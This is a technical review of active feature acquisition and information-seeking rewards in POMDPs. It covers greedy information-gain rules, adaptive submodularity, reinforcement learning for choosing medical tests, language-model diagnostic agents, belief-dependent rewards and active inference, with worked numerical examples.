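A doctor who orders tests before making a diagnosis also has to decide between hypotheses, but usually can't reduce the chance of error by repeating one test, and so has to combine different tests, each worth buying only once. Machine learning researchers call this problem active feature acquisition. A feature is any fact about a single case, such as a blood value or a scan. The agent buys features one at a time and then predicts the case's label, such as "ill" or "healthy".

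Aronsson, Rahbar and Chehreghani (2025), in *A Survey on Active Feature Acquisition Strategies*, set the problem up as a POMDP. The state consists of all the features $x_1,\dots,x_d$, the label $y$ and the set $S$ of features bought so far. Buying feature $a$ reveals $x_a$ and subtracts $\alpha c_a$ from the agent's reward, where $c_a$ is the price and $\alpha$ sets the weight of prices against errors. Stopping ends the episode with a prediction $f(x_S)$, based on the known values $x_S$, and subtracts a loss $\ell$ that depends on how wrong it is. No action changes the case itself. The best value is

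$$V(x_S)=\max\Big\{-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x_S),y)\mid x_S\big],\;\;\max_{a\notin S}\big(-\alpha c_a+\mathbb{E}[V(x_S,x_a)\mid x_S]\big)\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value of predicting now, and the second is the value of buying one more feature. Some versions set $\alpha$ to zero and instead cap the total price per case.

The features never change, so the list of known values contains everything relevant in the history, and the problem is also an ordinary MDP, though a very large one. With 20 yes-or-no features, each "yes", "no" or unknown, there are $3^{20}$ possible lists, or about 3.5 billion. The agent must also learn the probabilities, usually from past cases in which every feature and label is recorded, so it needs to acquire features only after training.

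### The greedy rule

Most methods avoid planning ahead. They estimate how much each feature would lower the entropy of the label on average, given what the agent already knows. This quantity is the conditional mutual information:

$$I(y;x_a\mid x_S)=H(y\mid x_S)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(y\mid x_S,x_a)\mid x_S\big].$$

Under the greedy rule, the agent chooses the feature with the highest information gain per unit cost, $I(y;x_a\mid x_S)/c_a$. In the two-state bet, the 70% test lowers entropy by 0.077 bits and the 90% test by 0.358 bits. If the first costs 1 and the second costs 5, they gain 0.077 and 0.072 bits per unit cost, so the agent chooses the 70% test first.

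A close variant subtracts the price instead of dividing by it. This rule is optimal if the agent may buy at most one more feature and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label. The expected gain from buying feature $a$ is then $I(y;x_a\mid x_S)-\alpha c_a$, and the agent should stop when no feature has a positive expected gain. The version that divides by price has no such stopping point, so designers have to add one, such as stopping when the remaining entropy falls below a set limit.

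### Two bits that are useless alone

Looking only one feature ahead can fail badly. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent coin flips, and let the label be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Either bit alone gives no information about the label, but together they determine it. Suppose a third feature, $x_3$, agrees with the label 70% of the time. Each feature costs 0.05, and a correct prediction earns a reward of 1.

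| Features bought | Information about the label (bits) | Accuracy | Reward after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| $x_1$ | 0 | 50% | 0.45 |
| $x_3$ | 0.12 | 70% | 0.65 |
| $x_3$ and $x_1$ | 0.12 | 70% | 0.60 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1 | 100% | 0.90 |

The greedy agent buys $x_3$. After that, neither remaining bit has any value on its own, so it stops at 0.65.

Planning two purchases ahead solves this example, but a label that depends in the same way on five bits requires planning five ahead. A method that takes less computation scores sets of features as if the agent had to buy all the features in a set at once. The agent buys one feature from the best set, looks at the result and scores the sets again. In this example, the method finds $x_1$ and $x_2$. Aronsson and colleagues note that it never overestimates the value of a purchase, but can underestimate it because it ignores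 that one result may determine what to buy next.

*AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a test called CUBE-NM, built around this weakness. Its features come in blocks of ten, and only one block is informative in each case. A separate feature indicates which block that is, but is unrelated to the label. With $n\ge2$ blocks and no noise, a greedy agent needs $13(2n+1)/16$ features on average for perfect accuracy (about 8.9 for five blocks), while the best policy needs 3.25. (The paper's text swaps the greedy and optimal figures in its examples.) The method that scores whole sets never picks the indicator first either, because the indicator is useful for choosing the next feature, and a set fixed in advance leaves no such choice.

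### When greedy choices come with a guarantee

Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, identified a condition under which a greedy agent provably does well. In one of their examples, an agent places sensors one at a time and sees whether each one works. Another sensor adds less coverage when more of the area is already covered.

To state the condition, let $\Delta(a\mid x_S)$ be the expected gain in some measure of usefulness from buying $a$ when the agent knows $x_S$. The measure is adaptive submodular if

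$$\Delta(a\mid x_S)\ge\Delta(a\mid x_T)$$

whenever $x_T$ contains all the results in $x_S$ and possibly more. In other words, no result may ever make another feature more useful than it was before. If gains are also never negative, and the agent may buy $k$ features at equal prices, the greedy agent achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the usefulness that the best policy achieves.

The proof compares the greedy agent with the best policy at every step. If the agent now ran the best policy's $k$ tests, it would close the whole gap between them. Because returns diminish, the best next test must close at least $1/k$ of the gap on average. After $k$ tests, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, which is less than $1/e$. Golovin and Krause also show that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction than $1-1/e$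 in general. Without diminishing returns, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction.

Mutual information does not satisfy the condition. In the exclusive-or example, $x_2$ provides no information before the agent knows $x_1$ and one full bit afterwards. Aronsson and colleagues add that the condition can fail even if the features are independent given the label. The two 70% tests from the two-state bet are an example. At first, each test is expected to lower entropy by 0.077 bits. If the first result is B, the agent becomes less certain, and the expected reduction from the second test rises to 0.111 bits. Averaged over both possible first results, the second test's expected reduction is only 0.068 bits, so returns do diminish on average. That is enough for a robot that selects a set of sensors before seeing any readings, as in Ghasemi and Topcu's method, but not for an agent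 that adapts to each result.

Golovin, Krause and others proposed a substitute called EC², which does satisfy the condition. It links every two possible cases that require different predictions and weights each link by the product of the two cases' probabilities. The greedy agent then buys the feature that removes the most weight per unit of cost. With only $x_1$ and $x_2$, there are four possible cases and four links. Learning $x_1$ removes three of the links, so the agent buys it even though $x_1$ alone gives no information about the label. But a feature that was just a coin flip, unrelated to the label, would also remove three quarters of the links. The guarantee covers the removal of links, so the agent can still waste money on useless features.

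### Greedy rules against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can in principle find policies that plan ahead. The agent practises on recorded cases with some features hidden, and receives its main reward only when it makes a prediction. To make learning easier, some researchers also reward the agent for each informative test, but Aronsson and colleagues warn that this pushes it back towards greedy behaviour.

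Schütz and colleagues compared the approaches on eleven datasets, including medical records, handwritten digits and CUBE-NM. In the main experiments, every feature had the same price and all methods used the same predictor. When agents could decide when to stop, greedy methods were often among the best. The method that scores whole sets did clearly better on three datasets: CUBE-NM, images of clothing and a clinical trial. Agents trained by reinforcement learning generally did not match it, and their results often varied widely between runs.

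On CUBE-NM with a fixed budget, one reinforcement learning agent learned to acquire the indicator, though not always first, and was the most accurate at small budgets. Another agent never acquired it. On some other datasets, including one on diabetes, acquiring the same features for every case worked about as well as any adaptive method.

These results favour greedy rules as a default, but they depend on which datasets researchers use. Datasets with every feature on record are also unusual in medicine, where doctors order only some of the tests. If an agent requests a test the doctor never ordered, the records contain no result, so nobody can tell how well its choice would have worked. Aronsson and colleagues also point out that recent comparisons rarely include older, simpler decision trees that take prices into account.

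### Selecting heart scans

*Reinforcement Learning for Active Modality Selection During Diagnosis* (Bernardino et al., 2022) applies reinforcement learning to medical imaging. After each scan or test, the agent either requests another or makes a diagnosis. Its reward is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one, minus a constant $\lambda$ times the total penalty for the tests, which can include discomfort and risk as well as money.

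Many methods fill in missing features with guesses so that one model can handle every case. Bernardino and colleagues instead train separate models for every combination of features the agent might have:

1. They start with the full set of features, where the agent can only diagnose, and calculate the reward for each patient.
2. They move to combinations with one feature fewer. For each possible next purchase, they train a regression model to predict the reward that will follow from what the agent knows so far.
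3. They repeat this for smaller and smaller combinations until the agent knows nothing. At each point, the policy takes the action with the highest predicted reward.

Each additional test leads to a larger combination, so the method needs only one pass through the combinations. This makes it practical for datasets of a few hundred patients.

They used two such datasets. One has 531 heart patients with 11 features each, and the other has five kinds of ultrasound recording from 188 people with high blood pressure and 60 without. They report that choosing tests for each patient improved classification under a limited budget. *Machine learning for the generation of personalized image analysis protocol in echocardiography* (2023) describes the resulting protocol for what appears to be the same ultrasound group. It always starts with blood flow through the mitral valve, which was enough for 158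 people. Another 56 also needed the flow through the aortic valve, 19 needed a measure of how the heart muscle stretches, and 15 needed the remaining recordings. The average was 1.44 images per person. An agent that looked at no images and always diagnosed high blood pressure would be right 76% of the time, because that share of the participants had it.

Five recordings have only 32 combinations, but the number doubles with each added feature. In *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies*, Bernardino, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 56 features, which have about $7\times10^{16}$ combinations, by training models for only 200 of those combinations. To decide which to add, they sample larger combinations and give each patient the reward of whichever would suit that patient best. Like the QMDP rule, this is too optimistic because it assumes the agent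 will know which combination to choose. As a result, the search spends much of its time on small combinations. On a spam-filtering task, it did better than adding combinations at random when each feature had a cost of 0.05, but worse when the cost was 0.01 and acquiring many features was worthwhile.

On the heart data, an exercise test is very informative but expensive, so the agent reserved it for patients whose diagnosis cheaper tests could not settle. At a similar average cost, the agent was more accurate than a rival method that selects features in fixed groups. But when every patient could have at most three features, the rival was slightly better on three of the four datasets. The abstract's claim to outperform existing methods therefore holds mainly when the agent can spend more on some patients than on others.

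### Measuring and treating the same patient

In all these examples, the agent's work ends with a prediction. In *Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Active Feature Acquisition* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2020), the agent also treats the patient. At each step, it chooses a control action and a set of features to measure. This is a combined model like the ACNO-MDP, except that each measured feature carries its own penalty and the agent can measure part of the state instead of all or nothing. Yin and colleagues also assume that measuring doesn't change the patient. But treatment does, so old results go out of date and the agent may need to repeat a measurement.

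The agent estimates the features it did not measure using a sequential variational autoencoder, a type of generative neural network. One part of the network compresses the history of measurements and actions into a short list of numbers. Another part reconstructs all the current features from this list, and training penalises errors on both the measured and unmeasured ones. The agent then learns its treatment and measurement policies using the list as its summary of the patient.

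In the sepsis test, a simulated patient can receive antibiotics, ventilation and drugs that raise blood pressure. The agent can measure heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, and each measurement subtracts 0.01 from its reward. It earns 1 if the patient is discharged and loses 1 if the patient dies. Measuring all four at each of the 30 steps would subtract 1.2, more than the agent earns for a discharge.

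The table shows the average squared error in the unmeasured features for three versions of the generative model.

| Generative model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ignores history, trained only on measured features | 0.844 |
| Ignores history, trained on all features | 0.484 |
| Uses history, trained on all features | 0.183 |

Better guesses also led to better treatment. Over ten runs, the agent that used history discharged over 5% more patients than the best alternative. It did about as well with half the measurements as an agent that took them all. In a second task, the agent steered a ball and lost reward for each quarter of the image it chose to see. An agent without a pre-trained model failed to learn this task. The agent using the full method often looked in the quarter where the ball was.

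Yin and colleagues trained the generative model on 2,000 simulated episodes with every feature visible, and the savings don't count those measurements. For sepsis, there could be up to 240,000 of them. In Nam and colleagues' observe-before-planning, the agent also measures everything at first, but it loses reward for doing so. Yin and colleagues compared their method only with other neural networks, so the experiments don't show how it would perform against a POMDP planner.

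### Language models that order tests

A language model can request tests without training for the task, because it already has some medical knowledge. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) evaluates models that read text and images on diagnostic puzzles, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. The model sees part of the evidence, keeps a list of candidate diagnoses, and can ask for more evidence at a price before it answers.

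On its own, the language model stopped requesting information too early, which kept costs low but led to mistakes. The paper therefore uses a separate trained policy, PolicyNet, to choose what to request and when to stop, while the language model makes the diagnosis. This balanced accuracy and cost better than letting the language model decide when to stop.

PolicyNet also did better than the same model given all the evidence at once in all six test settings, though the margin was small where scores were already near their maximum. Both versions used the same candidate diagnoses and output format, so the difference came from the order of the evidence and the decision to stop. This is consistent with Good's theorem that free information cannot hurt, because the theorem assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly, and a language model that loses track of the important evidence among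 the rest does not. The paper treats the effect as a failure of the models and does not suggest that doctors should want less evidence. Some of the tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so newer models may handle the full evidence better.

*SCOPE-AD* (2026) prices tests in dollars. Its agent decides whether a person has normal cognition, mild impairment or Alzheimer's disease, using records of 2,218 people. Age and other basic facts are free, and the agent can buy seven other groups of data. Cognitive tests cost \$50, blood markers \$232, a genetic test \$283 and spinal fluid markers \$574. At these prices, the greedy rule would start with the spinal fluid markers only if they gave more than 11 times as much information as the cognitive tests. The paper compares its planner with two language models, MedGemma-27B and Qwen2.5-32B, and with other agents that acquire tests step by step.

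This benchmark's records are also incomplete. Only 43% of the people in the test set have blood markers on file, and 72% have spinal fluid markers. The agent knows from the start which data exist for each person and cannot request the rest. Its score therefore reflects how well it chooses among tests already done, whereas a doctor could order any of the seven.

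## Rewarding the agent for what it knows

A surveillance robot has to know where people are in a building, and they keep moving, so its knowledge is soon out of date. Its task therefore never ends with a final answer, as the diagnosis of an unchanging case does. The robot may also never use this knowledge itself. In *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020) point out that someone else, such as a human guard, often decides how to react, and the model leaves that person out. In that case the agent's only task is to gather knowledge, and the designer has to find a way to reward it for what it knows.

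### Why a reward on states is not enough

In an ordinary POMDP, the expected reward at a given belief is an average over the states. With two states A and B, and probability $p$ of A, it is

$$p\,r_A+(1-p)\,r_B,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. At $p=0.5$, the agent earns exactly halfway between what it earns when it is certain of A and when it is certain of B. No choice of $r_A$ and $r_B$ can make both kinds of certainty more rewarding than doubt.

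A common workaround is to reward the robot for being in the same room as its target. Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues (2010) explain in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* that this fails to reward the robot for locating the target by elimination. Suppose an object is in one of four rooms and the robot has searched three of them without finding it. The robot now knows where the object is, but it gets no reward until it enters the fourth room. Adding the robot's whole history to the state would solve the problem, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially.

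Araya-López and colleagues accept that one could argue information is always a means to some end, so a complete model would include what people do with it. But they reply that designers often separate the search for information from its use, especially in surveillance and exploration, where nobody knows in advance what the agent will find.

### Making the reward depend on the belief

Their model, the ρ-POMDP, keeps the states, actions and observations of a POMDP but replaces $R(s,a)$ with a belief-dependent reward $\rho(b,a)$. One example is negative entropy, shifted so that it is never below zero:

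$$\rho(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s).$$

With two states, this reward is 0 when they are equally likely and 1 when the agent is certain. The reward can instead be the distance between the agent's belief and the uniform belief, in which every state is equally likely. It can also include ordinary costs, such as energy.

Many POMDP planners rely on the value function being convex, and a new reward could destroy this property. Araya-López and colleagues prove that the value function stays convex if $\rho$ is convex. The proof goes one step at a time:

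1. Suppose the value with $n-1$ steps to go, $V_{n-1}$, is convex. Take two beliefs, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and mix them with weights $w$ and $1-w$ to get $b$.
2. After an action and an observation $o$, the updated version of $b$ is a mix of the updated versions of $b_1$ and $b_2$. Their weights are $wP(o\mid b_1)/P(o\mid b)$ and $(1-w)P(o\mid b_2)/P(o\mid b)$.
3. Because $V_{n-1}$ is convex, its value at this mix is at most the weighted average of its values at the two updated beliefs. Multiplying by $P(o\mid b)$ cancels the denominators, so the term for $o$ in the Bellman equation is convex in $b$.
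4. Adding these terms to $\rho$ and taking the maximum over actions both preserve convexity, so $V_n$ is convex too.

As with ordinary rewards, a free measurement that leaves the state unchanged therefore cannot lower the agent's expected total.

### Replacing a curve with tangents

Ordinary POMDP solvers work with value functions made of finitely many linear pieces, but negative entropy is curved and would need infinitely many. Araya-López and colleagues approximate it from below. They choose a finite set of beliefs, draw the tangent plane to $\rho$ at each one, and use whichever tangent is highest at any given belief. Ordinary solvers then need only small changes.

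For negative entropy, the tangent at a belief $b'$ has a simple form, apart from the constant $\log_2|S|$:

$$\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b'(s).$$

At belief $b$, the gap between the curve and its tangent at $b'$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of $b$ from $b'$. With two states and tangents at $p=0.3$ and $p=0.7$, the error is largest when the agent is certain, at 0.51 bits. Adding tangents at 0.1 and 0.9 reduces the largest error to 0.15 bits. With a discount factor of 0.95, errors of this size can add up to 3 bits over time, out of a maximum total of 20.

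The general bound has the same structure. Let $\delta$ be the greatest distance from any belief to the nearest tangent point. Then the error in the value function is at most

$$\frac{C\,\delta^{\alpha}}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the reward and the number of states. The usual proof for such approximations assumes that the reward has a limited slope, but entropy becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. Araya-López and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, which limits the difference between two rewards to a multiple of the distance between the beliefs raised to a power $\alpha\le1$. For entropy, any $\alpha$ below 1 will do.

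The extra computation depends on the number of tangents, because an exact solver has to combine every tangent with every candidate plan. With four tangents, the 300,000 candidates in the first section's example become 1.2 million. Araya-López and colleagues did not run any experiments.

Planners that search forward from the present belief can use a curved reward directly, but as Veiga and Renoux explain, they then need to calculate the full belief at every point in the search. POMCP is fast partly because it simulates single states instead. A variant, ρPOMCP, carries additional sampled states through the search to roughly estimate the uncertainty at each point.

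### Paying for correct guesses

Spaan and co-authors found a way to reward knowledge within an ordinary POMDP. In their POMDP with information rewards (POMDP-IR), the agent takes a normal action at each step, such as moving or switching on a camera, and also guesses the hidden state. The guess changes nothing in the world but earns a reward if it is right. If a correct guess earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best guess is the most likely state, and its expected reward is $\max_s b(s)$.

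The designer can also let the agent decline to guess and earn 0. Renoux, Veiga and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Decision-Theoretic Model for Information Gathering and Communication Planning*, give the rule for making the agent guess only when its probability of being right is above a threshold $\beta$:

$$r_{\text{right}}=\frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\,r_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $r_{\text{wrong}}$ is the size of the penalty for a wrong guess. For a threshold of 75%, a right guess could earn 1 and a wrong one lose 3.

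Renoux and colleagues apply this to a robot that patrols a corridor, watches an alarm and reports its colour to a human operator. The robot also estimates what the operator believes, and it earns a reward when it commits to the correct colour and the operator believes it too. In their simulations, the robot sent only relevant information and adapted to an unreliable channel.

The rewards are meant to make the robot commit only if it is sufficiently sure of both the alarm's colour and the operator's belief. However, the formula compares the product of the two probabilities with $\beta^2$. With a threshold of $\beta=0.8$, a robot that is 95% sure of the colour but only 70% sure that the operator knows it will still commit, because $0.95\times0.7=0.665$ is above $0.64$.

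Satsangi and colleagues prove that POMDP-IR is equivalent to a ρ-POMDP whose reward is piecewise linear. Each tangent becomes a guess whose reward is the tangent's value in the true state. For example, the tangents at 0.3 and 0.7 become two guesses, each with a reward of −0.51 bits when right and −1.74 bits when wrong. Guesses don't affect the future, so the agent always makes the one with the highest expected reward, which equals the height of the highest tangent. A sensing policy therefore has the same value in both models, and the error bound for tangents also applies to guesses.

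The proof also shows how to save computation. An agent that selects 2 of 10 cameras and guesses which of 2,500 cells a person is in has 45 × 2,500 = 112,500 joint actions. Because the guess and the camera choice don't affect each other, a planner can optimise them separately, with 45 + 2,500 = 2,545 options. Satsangi and colleagues reduce the work further by adding cameras one at a time, as Ghasemi and Topcu did for a single step. They prove an error bound for planning over many steps, provided adding cameras has diminishing returns. On tracking data from a shopping mall, this planner did almost as well as a search over all camera sets and took a fraction of the time.

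### The same test under different rewards

Whether a measurement is worth taking can depend on which of these rewards the agent receives. In the two-state bet from the first section, the agent's belief in A is 0.8, and the 70% test moves it to 0.90 or 0.63. The table shows the expected reward for knowledge with and without the test. The rows use different units, so only the sign of the gain can be compared between them.

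| Reward for knowledge | Without the test | With the test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 0.278 | 0.355 | 0.077 |
| Tangents at 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0 |
| Tangents at 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.241 | 0.349 | 0.108 |
| Guess: 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0 |
| Optional guess, threshold 75% (0.25 if right, −0.75 if wrong) | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| Optional guess, threshold 95% (0.05 if right, −0.95 if wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

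The test lowers entropy but, as in the original bet, doesn't change the best guess. An agent that may decline to guess can benefit from the same test, because it can decline after a result of B. If the threshold is 95%, neither result makes the agent sure enough to guess, so the test is useless again.

The tangents matter as much as the curve they approximate. With two tangents, the planner calculates no benefit from the test, and with four it overestimates the benefit by 40%. A designer is therefore safer starting from the questions the user will ask.

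### Learning where to look with neural networks

All these methods need a model of the world to calculate beliefs. *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards* (Satsangi, Lim and colleagues, 2020) trains an agent without such a model. Its deep anticipatory network (DAN) has two neural networks that learn together. One chooses which sensor to use, and the other predicts the hidden variable from everything seen so far. The first network receives a reward of 1 whenever the second predicts correctly. The training data must include the hidden variable's true values, but the agent never has to calculate a belief.

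To justify this reward, Satsangi and colleagues compare it with negative entropy. If the hidden variable has $n$ possible values, and one shifts the prediction reward by a suitable constant, the two differ by at most

$$\ln(e+n-1)-1,$$

with entropy measured in natural logarithms. This is 0.31 for two values. For the 2,500 cells of their tracking task it is 6.8, while entropy itself ranges only from 0 to 7.8. The difference reaches this limit when the agent is certain, so the bound cannot be improved for this reward. They show that adding more kinds of guess, including an option to abstain, would reduce it. But if the user wants to know which cell a person is in, correct predictions are a more natural goal than low entropy anyway.

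The tracking data came from four hours of recordings by 13 cameras in a shopping mall. At each of 12 steps, the agent chose one of 10 cameras and predicted the person's position. DAN did better than random camera choice. It also did better than an agent rewarded for choosing a camera that could see the person, even though that agent had an easier test, in which any sighting counted as a correct prediction. A particle filter, which tracks the belief with sampled positions, got at most 3.5 predictions right per track, less than half of DAN's score. Its movement model assumed Gaussian noise, which may not match how shoppers move.

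In a second experiment, the agent identified handwritten digits by uncovering one part of the image at a time. The digit stayed the same throughout, as in active feature acquisition. An agent rewarded for a correct prediction at every step learned much faster than one rewarded only at the end, even when the test counted only the final prediction. The agent rewarded at every step was right on more than 10 of 12 steps on average, so it usually needed only one or two glimpses.

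### Exploring to learn the model

The agent may also try to learn how the world works. In *Active Learning of MDP Models* (2011), Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues consider an agent that sees the state but doesn't know the transition probabilities, and has no task besides learning them. It might be building a simulator, or preparing for a task chosen later. The agent has to reach a state before it can try an action there, whereas an agent learning which bandit arm is best can sample any arm at any time.

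The agent counts how often each next state has followed each state and action, and these counts determine its belief about the transition probabilities. Araya-López and colleagues measure what it has learned in three ways: the fall in the variance of the estimates, the fall in their entropy, and a statistical distance between the old and new beliefs. The reward for each step is the improvement it brings. For variance and entropy, these rewards add up exactly to the total improvement, so the agent can get feedback at each step instead of only at the end.

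They also test a much simpler reward, $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has already tried the action in the current state, plus its starting counts. With five possible next states and a starting count of one for each, the first try earns 1/5, the second 1/6 and the 96th 1/100.

Exact planning is again intractable, so the agent plans with its average model and current rewards, takes one action, updates the counts and plans again. This plan is only an approximation because it ignores that the agent will learn less from a second visit than from the first.

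The main experiment uses a chain of five states. One action moves the agent a step along the chain and the other returns it to the start. In the basic version, each action has the opposite effect 20% of the time. An agent that acts at random spends only one step in 16 at the far end. In a harder version, the forward action fails half the time, and that share drops to one step in 256.

Over 100 trials, the planning agent learned much faster than the random one, which needed several hundred more steps to reach the same quality. An agent that considered only the next step did very badly because it didn't travel to the far end. The simple count reward worked almost as well as the three more complicated ones. In a bandit problem, where every action is always available, planning made little difference.

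*Active Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) studies a related problem in which each state has an unknown average value, as in a survey of pollution across a city. The agent has to estimate all the averages accurately, which takes more visits to noisier states. It doesn't know the noise levels at first, so it must also learn those as it travels.

### Reactive and active sensing

Veiga and Renoux surveyed 51 papers in which information is the main goal. They call an agent "reactive" if its reward depends on events in the world, such as being in the same room as a target. An "active" agent reasons explicitly about what it knows. In the example with four rooms, the active agent counts the object as found after seeing three empty rooms, while the reactive agent still has to visit the fourth.

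The boundary between reactive and active agents is less clear in practice. Veiga and Renoux class some agents as reactive even though these agents earn rewards for identifying a state correctly, much like agents in POMDP-IR, which counts as active. They acknowledge that these cases are borderline, and they draw the distinction mainly because POMDP-IR has a rule for deriving the rewards from a chosen level of certainty, whereas designers of the older systems set them by trial and error. They also class Ghasemi and Topcu's method as reactive, although it selects sensors by how much they reduce entropy. The categories therefore reflect a method's generality more than its mathematics.

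Veiga and Renoux found that general methods for active sensing had rarely been used in practice. They list only three single-agent applications. Two help robots find objects in homes, and the third manages an electricity grid while protecting customers' privacy. Most practical systems used solutions designed for a single problem.

Another gap is in recognising an opponent's goal, where the agent only observes the opponent in most methods. Veiga and Renoux found only one framework, by Shen and How, in which the agent acts to learn whether an opponent is neutral or hostile. This framework rewards the agent for its belief about the opponent.

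### Adding an information bonus to ordinary reward

Most real agents also have other work to do. The simplest way to combine both aims is a weighted sum:

$$\omega\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+(1-\omega)\,\rho(b,a).$$

Veiga and Renoux consider such hybrid rewards the best choice for practical problems, where the agent must weigh information against energy, maintenance and communication costs. But if the agent needs information only to earn $R$, the bonus is unnecessary in principle, because the belief version of the Bellman equation already accounts correctly for the value of measurements.

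The argument for a bonus is that few agents can solve that equation. An agent that looks only a few steps ahead may not see the reward that a measurement will eventually bring, especially if rewards are rare. Eck, Soh and colleagues address this with potential-based shaping. The designer chooses a function $\Phi(b)$ that is higher for better beliefs, and the agent receives an additional $\gamma\Phi(b')-\Phi(b)$ when its belief changes from $b$ to $b'$. Over $h$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and leave

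$$\gamma^h\Phi(b_h)-\Phi(b_0).$$

The second term is the same for every plan. The first term acts as an estimate of how useful the agent's final belief will be. It vanishes as $h$ grows, so a planner that could look ahead forever would behave as if there were no bonus.

The two 70% tests from the first section show how this can help. Each costs 0.015, and the best plan is to buy one and then buy the second only if the first result is B. An agent that looks only one step ahead never buys the first test. Suppose it receives a bonus of $k$ for each bit by which it expects a test to lower its entropy. The first test yields 0.077 bits, so the agent buys it if $k$ is above 0.20. After a result of A, the second test would yield 0.042 bits, so the agent stops there if $k$ is below 0.35. Any $k$ between these values leads it to the best plan. With a larger bonus, it always buys both tests and loses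 0.004 on average. If only one test is available, an agent with $k=0.3$ buys it and wastes the full 0.015.

An information-seeking agent may also receive less reward on average but receive it more steadily. *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments* (2025) compares two simulated foragers that gather evidence in the same way but use different rules for when to commit to a choice. The forager that maximised reward obtained more on average, but the one that maximised information obtained its reward more reliably, even when the environment or the forager's own model changed.

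### Active inference

Active inference, a theory that began in neuroscience, builds the bonus into the objective. It describes perception and action as minimising "free energy", a measure of how badly an agent's internal model fits its surroundings. The agent has a preference distribution $\tilde P(o)$, which gives high probability to the observations it wants. In the common version that Wei analyses, the agent chooses actions to maximise the sum over future steps of

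$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\tilde P(o)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D(b^{a,o}\,\|\,b^{a})\big],$$

where $b^a$ is the belief it predicts before the observation and $b^{a,o}$ the belief after it. The first term, called pragmatic value, plays the part of an ordinary reward. The second, called epistemic value, is the expected information gain.

How much reward the agent will give up for information depends on how the designer sets the preferences, even though both terms are in the same units, which supporters like. Suppose the agent in the two-state bet gives winning a preferred probability of 0.9 and losing 0.1. A win is then worth $\ln 9$, or 2.20, more than a loss. The 70% test is worth 0.053 in the same units, so the agent would give up 2.4 percentage points of its chance of winning to take this useless test. With preferences of 0.99 and 0.01, it would give up only 1.2 points.

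Wei shows that the agent's planning problem is an MDP over beliefs in which future observations never change the belief. The agent plans its actions as if it could not react to what it observes. Without the second term, it would therefore have no reason to give up reward for a test. Wei's main result is a bound on the reward such an agent loses compared with an optimal POMDP agent, and it explains the information bonus as compensation for the observations that the plan leaves out. The bonus makes planning easier, but it rewards the amount of information gained, even when the agent can do little with it.

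Wei also proves that this objective is concave in the belief, whereas the ordinary POMDP reward is linear. Negative entropy rewards the agent for being certain, but information gain rewards it only for reducing its uncertainty, so under information gain the agent must become uncertain again to keep receiving reward. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task.

For example, suppose a machine tosses a coin inside a closed box at every step, and the coin is unrelated to the task. Each look yields one bit. If the agent values a bit at 0.02 and the penalty for a look is 0.01, it will look at every step, and with a discount factor of 0.95 the penalties will add up to 0.2. The designer can prevent this by rewarding only information about chosen features, such as people's positions. That would not stop the agent from taking the 70% test, because the test is about one of the chosen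 features.

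## How the frameworks compare

Two agents with the same sensor in the same world may use it differently if one is rewarded for certainty and the other for what it does with the information. The table compares ten models on what is rewarded and on five other points.

| Model | A measurement returns | What the agent gives up | Does measuring affect the world? | Does the hidden thing change? | Does the agent know the model? | What the agent maximises |
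|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACNO-MDP | The exact state | A price per look | No | Yes | In planning, yes; in learning, no | Reward minus prices |
| AOMDP | The exact hidden part of the state | Later reward | Yes | Yes | No | Reward |
| Policy queries | The action an expert recommends | A price per query | No | The state does, the model doesn't | No | Reward minus prices |
| Active bandit | The reward of the arm it plays | A price per observation | No | No | No | Reward minus prices |
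| Collapsing bandit | One patient's state | A call to someone else | Yes, the call also treats | Yes | Yes | Patients taking their medicine |
| Monitored MDP | The reward | A price, or the effort of switching on a monitor | Only the monitor | No | No | All reward, seen or unseen |
| Sensors on a budget | Noisy readings of the state | Part of each step's budget | No | Yes | Yes | Reward, but it picks sensors by entropy |
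| Hypothesis testing | A noisy test result | One test | No | No | Yes | A correct answer, minus the tests |
| Active feature acquisition | One fact about a case | A price, or part of a budget | No | No | Learned from past cases | A correct prediction, minus prices |
| Belief-dependent reward | A noisy observation | Whatever the action costs | Sometimes | Usually | Usually | Certainty |

### Which differences are only notation

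An ACNO-MDP is an ordinary POMDP in which each pair $(a,m)$ counts as one action, with a special observation rule:

$$O(s',(a,1),s')=1,\qquad O(s',(a,0),\bot)=1.$$

Kapoor and Nair list four earlier papers, the earliest by Hansen in 1994, that describe the same problem under other names. The oracle model of Armstrong-Crews and Veloso differs slightly because consulting the oracle takes a whole step. If an agent's expected future reward is 15 and the discount factor is 0.95, a one-step delay reduces that reward by 0.75, even if there is no separate penalty for consulting the oracle.

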